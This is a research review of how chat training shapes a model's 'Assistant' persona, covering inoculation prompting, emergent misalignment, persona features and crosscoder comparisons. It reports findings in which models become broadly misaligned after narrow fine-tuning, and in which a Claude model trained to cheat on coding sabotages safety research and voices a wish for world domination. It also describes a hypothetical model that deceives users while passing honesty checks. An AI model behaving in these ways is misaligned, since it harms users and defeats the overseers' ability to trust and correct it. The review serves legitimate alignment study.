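In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method. They placed the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example and removed it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but their answers to other questions were misaligned far less often. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. Anthropic has used this approach with reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, and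 that explicitly asking it to cheat during training removed these side effects.

In the persona account, the prompt explains the behaviour, so the behaviour is no longer evidence about the Assistant's usual character. Tan and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve a speaker. The prompt makes the training replies less surprising, and training changes a model less when the model already gives the reply a high probability. The two explanations are hard to separate. In the example with three coders, the weights moved more for the unrequested reply, which was also the more surprising one, with a probability of 0.02 compared with 0.79 for the requested reply.

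Some of their experiments help distinguish the two. Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained it with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often in capitals. Writing in Spanish is hardly a character, so inoculation evidently also works on traits that don't define a character. In another experiment, they taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. What a model has learned about a speaker can therefore affect how it learns from a reply, even if inoculation works through a more general mechanism.

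In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly different prompts brought out a trait before training. This measurement predicted how much of the trait the model acquired from the data. In one case, the prompt brought out more of the trait than the training replies contained, and training was then expected to reduce it. The surprise explanation implies this, since a reply can also be surprising because it shows too little of a trait.

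Inoculation has limits that neither explanation clearly predicts. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then tested it with harmless system prompts, including one that described a direct, honest assistant. Some of these brought the misalignment back, although they did not make the original model misaligned. In the Hitler experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Telling the finished model never to adopt unexpected characters often had much the same effect as the inoculation prompt. This should not happen if the prompt works only as information about the speaker, so the model seems also to have linked the character to the prompt's words.

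### A feature for morally questionable characters

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

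The researchers call the most effective of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. In pretraining documents, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts that try to get around a chat model's rules by telling it to adopt a persona. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcastic fictional characters.

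These features fit the persona account well. During pretraining, a model needs to represent villains and sarcastic speakers to predict what they say. Such speakers are more likely to give bad medical advice, so making their features more active lowers the loss on that advice, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too. In a separate experiment, reasoning models rewarded for incorrect advice sometimes named a new character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

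The kind of error in the training data also affected the character the model adopted. Training on obviously incorrect advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, led to more absurd or satirical answers than training on subtly incorrect advice, and to more activity in the feature for sarcasm in fiction. This makes sense if the model is in effect inferring who would give such advice, because a swindler's advice is more plausible than a joker's. The comparison used only one training run per dataset.

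The quotations give reason to be cautious about the word "persona". A villain quoted in a novel is not the implied author, and neither is the landlord quoted in the forum post. The feature might represent a kind of speech that both villains and misaligned assistants produce. It also does not represent a whole character. Steering with it increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, which increased when steering with other features, such as the one for satire. No single feature produced the same pattern of behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

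In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning made features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm more active, and features for safety and the assistant's identity less active. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This connects the features to pretraining text more directly than examples of what activates them do. Retraining without such stories would show whether the features depend on them.

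The work on persona vectors reached a related result without an autoencoder. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning, system prompts and examples in the conversation all shift a model's traits along the same directions. A prompt only changes what the model is conditioning on, so Marks and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can also be seen as conditioning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer can flag replies likely to change the model's character before training on them, by comparing each reply's activations with the original model's along a persona vector.

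Other studies support the more limited claim that chat training reuses existing representations. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotion equally well in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors taken from a base model during pretraining can still steer its chat version. Both results suggest reuse, but chat training could reuse representations without selecting a speaker. Marks and colleagues add that reused representations may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

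### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

The loss of earlier safety training can't be the main cause of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Misalignment also appeared when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and receives only a score. This is evidence against the explanation that the model picks up a malicious tone from the training replies, which a language model wrote under instructions to be wrong.

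A commenter in an online discussion raised the more basic objection that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and poorly trained. Suppose the three coders start with weights of 0.95, 0.001 and 0.049 instead. After the same unrequested code, the malicious coder has a weight of only 0.03 and the careless one 0.91, so the account predicts sloppiness without malice. Marks replied that the training examples don't look like honest mistakes. He estimated that about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file for no apparent reason. This makes malice a more reasonable guess, but predictions made in advance would be better evidence, and nobody measured before the experiment how often malicious and careless authors write such code.

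Tan and colleagues found a case that is harder to explain by malice. They fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model still detects bad intent in the answers. The model could instead associate odd tastes with contrarian or sarcastic people, or any sufficiently unusual training might weaken the Assistant's normal behaviour. If every such result counts as evidence of a hidden persona, the account becomes hard to test.

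Literal conditioning fails in a different way, by making wrong quantitative predictions. In the original example, ten unrequested insecure replies would give the malicious coder 99% of the weight, and 6,000 would leave almost no uncertainty. Real models still give mostly acceptable answers, although even a malicious speaker might do that on many questions. Literal conditioning also predicts that reversing the training should be very slow. If honest coders nearly always write secure code and malicious ones do so half the time, each secure reply doubles the odds of honesty, while each insecure one had cut them by a factor of 500. Undoing 6,000 insecure replies would therefore take more than 50,000 secure ones, but Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 to reduce misalignment to 0.1%.

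The usual training procedure explains the difference, because it changes a model most when the model's predictions are poor. Once the model assigns high probability to insecure code, further examples change it little, and a few unexpected examples of secure code can change it back. The earlier training may still leave traces. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations. It then behaved almost normally unless the system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, in which case 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. Chat training may therefore shift a model's predictions about the speaker in the direction Bayes' rule would, but by a different amount.

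Other results suggest that a model can learn a character that depends on the setting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The researchers call such patterns "conditional personas". The persona selection model is consistent with them, since the conversation can always change how much weight each persona gets. But pretraining text presumably contains few people who are dangerous only when fishing comes up, so a narrow association with fish may be a simpler explanation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines more generally how the spread of a behaviour depends on how the persona that the training context brings out compares with the model's default.

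How far a trait spreads also depends on which part of the network changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a fine-tuned model shows a persona on prompts like its training data with how often it does so elsewhere. If both rates are converted with the inverse of the normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, they often lie close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{elsewhere}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{training-like}})$$

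With $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, a rate of 50% on training-like prompts would go with 16% elsewhere, and a rate of 84% would go with 50% elsewhere. For an unsafe persona, restricting training to three consecutive early layers gave a steeper line (a larger $\beta$) than restricting it to later ones. The training replies provide the same evidence about the speaker in both cases, so a theory based only on that evidence would not explain the difference.

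Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fits the narrow data without the wider misalignment. They found no clear case of a model that fitted the data equally well and was better aligned overall. They could also predict how aligned the answers to test questions would be after the narrow training, using activations recorded on those questions beforehand from either the pretrained model or the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to influence where misalignment appears, but this could be due to similarities between questions as much as to personas.

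### Whether fine-tuning can teach new abilities

The persona selection model is most plausible if chat training mainly brings out what a base model can already do. Marks and colleagues support this view with a 2025 study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. They also cite contrary evidence from Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

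Better performance after fine-tuning doesn't show whether training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can improve with more data in both cases. How much a model needs to change is more informative. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning. So few parameters can hardly store a complex new skill, which suggests that much of the ability was already in the model.

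The chess result rules out the claim that fine-tuning only selects among existing personas, but that claim isn't part of the persona selection model. A model could learn chess tactics during fine-tuning and use them when simulating an Assistant whose character came from pretraining. The result is stronger evidence against the view that fine-tuning is literally conditioning, because reweighting weak players can't produce moves that none of them could find.

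### Whether the Assistant explains everything

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant's character explains an important part of how chat models behave, but they are unsure whether it explains everything. Their main uncertainty is about agency, which roughly means preferring some outcomes and acting to bring them about. All of a chat model's agency may belong to the Assistant, or chat training may create some elsewhere in the network.

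The "masked shoggoth" picture, popular in online discussions, is at one extreme. In this picture, the network is an alien creature with goals of its own that plays the Assistant as long as this is useful and could stop doing so. The "operating system" view is at the other extreme, and holds that the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. This is close to janus's comparison with the laws of physics, though janus was writing about models trained only to predict text. In the forecast scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), chat training first fixes the identity of the simulated author, and long reinforcement learning then distorts it. Marks and colleagues do not commit to a position on this range.

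They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism chooses between personas. Suppose a base model has learned to write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Chat training then teaches the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads its users although neither character is lying, so a check of the Assistant's honesty would find nothing wrong.

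The evidence is mixed. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with the technical data that might follow it in a programming notebook, much as a base model would. This counts against the idea that a hidden agent is always pursuing its own goals. But Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip, in which one side meant a pleasant task and the other a harmful one. In one example, it gave the side with the pleasant task a probability of 88% and the other side 1%. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the message, while the base model usually stayed near 50%. The Assistant's preferences should not affect how a user's coin lands, so the chat model was no longer only predicting the text. The network may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other speakers the network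 writes.

Chat training also adds some features that the base model lacks, and longer training would give a model more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona. Marks and colleagues expect this to weaken one of their main arguments over time. They did not notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded chat training, but they offer this as an impression, without measurements.

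## What chat training leaves, changes and adds inside the model

According to the persona selection model, chat training selects the Assistant from the characters a base model already has. If training did nothing else, the model would represent texts and speakers as before, and only the speaker it expects would change. Training might also alter how the model uses those representations, or build new structure that predicting ordinary text never required. All three possibilities could produce the same polite chatbot, so researchers compare a base model with its chat version on the same text.

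### Features that carry over

To test whether a base model and its chat version represent text similarly, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and check whether its dictionary of directions can also reconstruct the chat version's activations. Marks and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Lieberum and colleagues, in which these autoencoders typically transfer well, though not perfectly.

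The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model has a loss of 1.70 on web text. Replacing its middle-layer activations with its own autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss to 1.78, and using the base model's autoencoder raises it only slightly more, to 1.80. Setting the activations to zero raises it to 10.37. These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of activation vectors that are unusually long, to which the base model's autoencoder transfers badly. Transfer fails altogether for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

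This is what pure selection predicts, but the test is lenient. The base model's autoencoder accounts for 60.9% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for the chat model's own autoencoder. The variation that the base autoencoder misses hardly matters for predicting web pages, but it might matter a good deal for refusing a request. Even if the two models share a dictionary, they may connect its entries to different replies.

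### Features found only in the chat model

To find what a base model's dictionary leaves out, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) developed the crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns features for both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works and why it can mislead. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder rebuilds their activations as

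$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature $j$ has a separate direction for each model but a single strength, $f_j$, computed from both models' activations. If the base model's direction shrinks to almost zero length, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, and Lindsey and colleagues counted it as chat-only.

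The trouble comes from the term that keeps the number of active features small. The original crosscoder adds this penalty to its reconstruction error:

$$\sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with an amount of 1 and directions of length 1. One shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a single direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may present one common concept as two differences. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine of 1 between their directions. The penalty can also shrink a base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature, but more weakly than the chat model does.

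The researchers checked each supposed chat-only feature by measuring how well its chat direction accounted for the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the check. The researchers then replaced the penalty with a fixed budget of active features, averaging 100 per token, so that duplicating a concept uses two places in the budget instead of one. This version found fewer chat-only features, but most were genuine. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1% of the features in this study were specific to the chat model.

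The genuine chat-only features respond to false information, personal questions to the model, various reasons for refusal, and the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the Assistant's begins. There are few of them, but a count treats all features as equally important. The special tokens come between the user's message and the reply, so whatever the model computes there can affect every word of the reply. Minder and colleagues report that the chat-only features from their improved crosscoder help close the gap between the base and chat models' predictions.

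A chat-only feature need not represent a new concept, either. The crosscoder activates each feature by the same amount for both models, so if the chat model applies a concept to a certain message and the base model applies it only elsewhere, the crosscoder needs a separate chat-only feature, even if the base model already has that direction. Base models already distinguish true statements from false ones, so the feature for false information may well be an existing distinction with a new use, which is selection with changes. The features for turn markers are better candidates for new structure, because predicting ordinary documents rarely requires knowing what a particular developer's markers mean.

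### How chat training changes the use of what a model represents

A comparison of features can't settle whether chat training changes how a model uses them. Laubrock studied this in six base models and their chat versions by comparing what each model represents about a text's authorship with what it answers. By authorship he means only whether a human wrote the text or an AI generated it, not which person wrote it or what that person was like, so his study bears on implied authors only indirectly.

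The German texts were chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock measured how well a probe or a model separated AI texts from human ones with

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where 0 is chance and 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. A negative value means that the human texts looked more like AI than the AI texts did. The probes had median scores of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The table gives the scores for the models' own answers to the same plain prompt, with the base model first and the final chat version second.

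| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21, −0.72 | 0.48, −0.34 | 0.01, −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36, −0.81 | −0.02, 0.07 | 1.64, 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68, −0.80 | −0.36, −1.01 | 0.55, −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07, 0.28 | −0.14, −0.45 | −0.12, −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23, −0.70 | 0.07, −0.07 | 0.43, −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05, −0.05 | 0.60, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.39 |

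The base models were already poor judges, and chat training made them worse in 14 of 18 comparisons and by 0.34 on average across the six families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The scores are based on the probabilities of the two answer words. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a negative score doesn't mean most answers were wrong.

Chat training also changed how the models used a proportion stated in the prompt. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so under Bayes' rule the log-odds that each text is AI-written should shift by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six chat versions shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, although they also gave more extreme probabilities in general.

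To locate the change, Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. The probes transferred with little loss at the tokens of the text itself, but at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 points of $d'$ on average in the upper third of the network. He then swapped activations between the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where most of the decline occurred. At layer 16 of 32, giving the base Apertus the fine-tuned model's activations for the textbook summaries left its score at 0.43. Giving it the activations for the question and answer cue that followed the summaries lowered its score to −0.42. The reverse swap raised the fine-tuned model's score from −0.04 to 0.41.

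From the middle of the network onward, the two versions represent the text similarly but use it differently. In the lower layers, the result depends on the model. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried between 22 and 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12, while in OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer. Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other, and found that the weights behind the decline were mostly in the early layers. However, a hybrid with the first eight layers from the base Apertus and the rest from the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, higher than either original, so the method can produce effects that neither original shows.

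Chat training improved answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but answers from the base models scored only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54, the test's maximum, for Apertus. In OLMo 2, the activations for the statement accounted for up to 82% of the improvement when the question came first and up to 75% when the statement came first. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes negated statements as well as how it answers.

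The outcomes may be opposite because OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, while Laubrock found none to judge whether a text was human. He tested this by fine-tuning the base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 labelled judgements of German news. With correct labels, the model's answers scored 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the summaries, compared with about zero for random labels. On the chat messages, correct labels lowered the score to −0.58, because some properties typical of AI news are typical of human chats. The model's answers to individual chats correlated at 0.68 with a news probe fitted to the base model, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The probes at the text itself hardly changed.

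The results fit selection with changes better than pure selection. Pure selection could explain why most of the chat versions took long words, nouns and hard-to-read prose as signs of an AI, although the AI messages in this collection were less formal than that. An Assistant who believed an outdated stereotype about chatbots would give the same answers with no change in how the network read the text. But the labels in the training study redirected the answers without any apparent change of character, and fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 read negation. These results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the cues were mostly lexical. Laubrock's background conversations did not reproduce the decline that followed the official fine-tuning, so its cause is still unknown.

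### Recognising text by the same persona

In a pilot for the same study, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. A chat model can do much better when asked whether it wrote the text itself. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. The model then answered "Me" or "Someone else" for every summary, in each of these roles and as the unmodified Assistant.

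Each cell in the resulting matrix of 23 judges by 22 writers gives the average probability of "Me". The mean is 0.78 for personas judging their own text, and no persona claimed another's summaries more readily than their writer did. The personas fall into two groups, one with the Assistant, librarian, professor and similar roles, and the other with the pirate, dragon, wizard and other flamboyant roles. Personas often claimed text from others in their own group but hardly ever from the other group. Claims within the second group were lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction.

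When the Assistant is the judge, a single measure explains most of the variation. G. averaged the activations at layer 5 under each persona's prompt and measured their distance from the Assistant's average. Across the 22 personas, this distance had a correlation of −0.88 with how readily the Assistant claimed the text. A measure of uncertainty did almost as well, with a correlation of −0.81:

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

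Here $H$ is the model's average uncertainty (entropy) about the next token as it reads persona $p$'s text, first as the Assistant and then as $p$. The Assistant disowns text when its uncertainty is much higher than $p$'s. Low uncertainty isn't enough for the model to claim a text as its own, because it also reads famous passages with little uncertainty and correctly disowns them.

One would expect the same rule to work for other judges, with the dragon's uncertainty compared with the pirate's when the dragon reads the pirate's text. For the most distinctive judges, this failed. The better predictor compared the judge with the Assistant, whoever had written the text:

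$$\Delta H_A(g; e) = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g)$$

where $g$ is the writer and $e$ the judge. G. tried each of the 22 personas in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best references, and no other persona did as well across them. For judges that resemble the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd out of 23. The base model was no better as their reference, ranking between 11th and 19th.

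G. suggests, but has not tested, that the model performs a rough likelihood-ratio test of whether the current persona or the Assistant wrote the text. The Assistant would always be available for comparison because every persona is an offset from it in activation space. But researchers create that offset by subtracting the Assistant's average, and they could subtract the librarian's instead. The evidence that the model uses the Assistant as a reference point is therefore that the uncertainty comparison succeeds, which is a correlation. The model may need only some standard of plain prose to compare a dragon's text with, and the Assistant is a good source of it.

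Some causal evidence suggests that uncertainty affects whether the Assistant claims a text as its own. When G. steered the first 29 layers towards low uncertainty, the Assistant claimed to have written nearly every summary, including those by humans. Steering towards high uncertainty made it disown nearly all of them. Steering only at the tokens before the summary had much of this effect, but steering only at the summary's own tokens made the Assistant claim fewer summaries in both directions. The judgement therefore depends heavily on the model's state when it begins to read the summary.

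Some of these findings are what we would expect if chat training only selected a speaker the base model could already represent. G. reports that base models can't recognise their own text, which makes sense if they have no settled voice, and fixing one speaker could give them one. The Assistant also claimed to have written the base model's summaries about as confidently as it claimed its own. When the chat model read a pirate's answer under a plain assistant prompt, the opening tokens were two to three times as surprising as under the pirate prompt, but the gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens, as we would expect if the model were still inferring the speaker from the text.

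The Assistant's role in the dragon's judgements is harder to explain if a prompt simply replaces one speaker with another, because the Assistant should then matter no more to a dragon than a librarian does. The result suggests selection with changes, which fits the features that Danilov and colleagues found in both the Assistant and the roles it plays. Base models can also be prompted with character sketches, but nobody has measured the same matrix on one, so chat training may not be the only source of the pattern.

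### The Assistant in other voices

Traits pass between the Assistant and other speakers in both directions. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 using phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our bodies" to explain why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would want to train either behaviour, and human speakers in the pretraining text are the obvious source, so these cases support selection.

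The coin-flip experiment shows the Assistant's traits appearing in text the model writes as the user. In one example, heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

That example alone could reflect a habit of writing "heads". Marks and colleagues made their 50 versions by pairing each of five tasks the Assistant prefers with each of five it dislikes, then swapping which side of the coin went with which task. They counted only "heads" and "tails" as results. The chat model still favoured the preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. The base model's result also rules out the explanation that people who write such messages tend to report the harmless outcome.

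Pure selection can't account for this. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into every speaker the model writes, which would be selection with changes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own, which would be new structure. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to expect events to turn out as the Assistant would like, which could be either. More simply, chat training may have taught the model to avoid any text that leads towards serious harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when it is given the heading and first step of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting. Testing the model with a coin flip between two harmless tasks, one of them tedious, would help to distinguish a preference from such avoidance.

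Such leaks occur only in some cases, but even in a chat the model can fall back on predicting a document that has no Assistant in it. For example, when a user's message contained only a placeholder from a computer program, Claude Opus 4.5 answered with many lines of Python, as if continuing a script that the placeholder might appear in.

### Fewer implied authors

If the Assistant influences every voice, different authors should become harder to tell apart. Hamilton raised this possibility in 2024 under the name "mode collapse". The prompts combined three options each for the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, the intended reader and the type of story, in two phrasings. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story for each of the 1,458 prompts. Topic analysis found recurring subjects in the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo, such as a village and its tree, whoever the author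 was supposed to be. It found no coherent topic in most of the stories by the two older models.

Hamilton suspected that too much chat training had caused the repetition, but the study had no base model for comparison. It also had only one story per prompt, so it couldn't measure whether two stories by the same requested author were more alike than stories by different ones. The older models' stories lacked a coherent topic, which may reflect weaker writing as much as a wider range of authors.

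Later results make a general loss of voices less likely. G. cites two other studies from 2024 as evidence that chat models' output has lost variety, but in G.'s own experiment the model could tell many of the characters apart by their writing. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate individual Reddit users, and the same model could then identify many of the familiar ones from the imitations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that traits weakened by preference training still responded to steering. Pure selection would produce this combination of a narrow default and other speakers available on request. These are favourable cases, though, because a character such as a pirate is easy to write and a familiar Reddit user has a known style. Hamilton asked for subtler differences, such as between an educated author and one with no education, where a partial loss would be easiest to miss.
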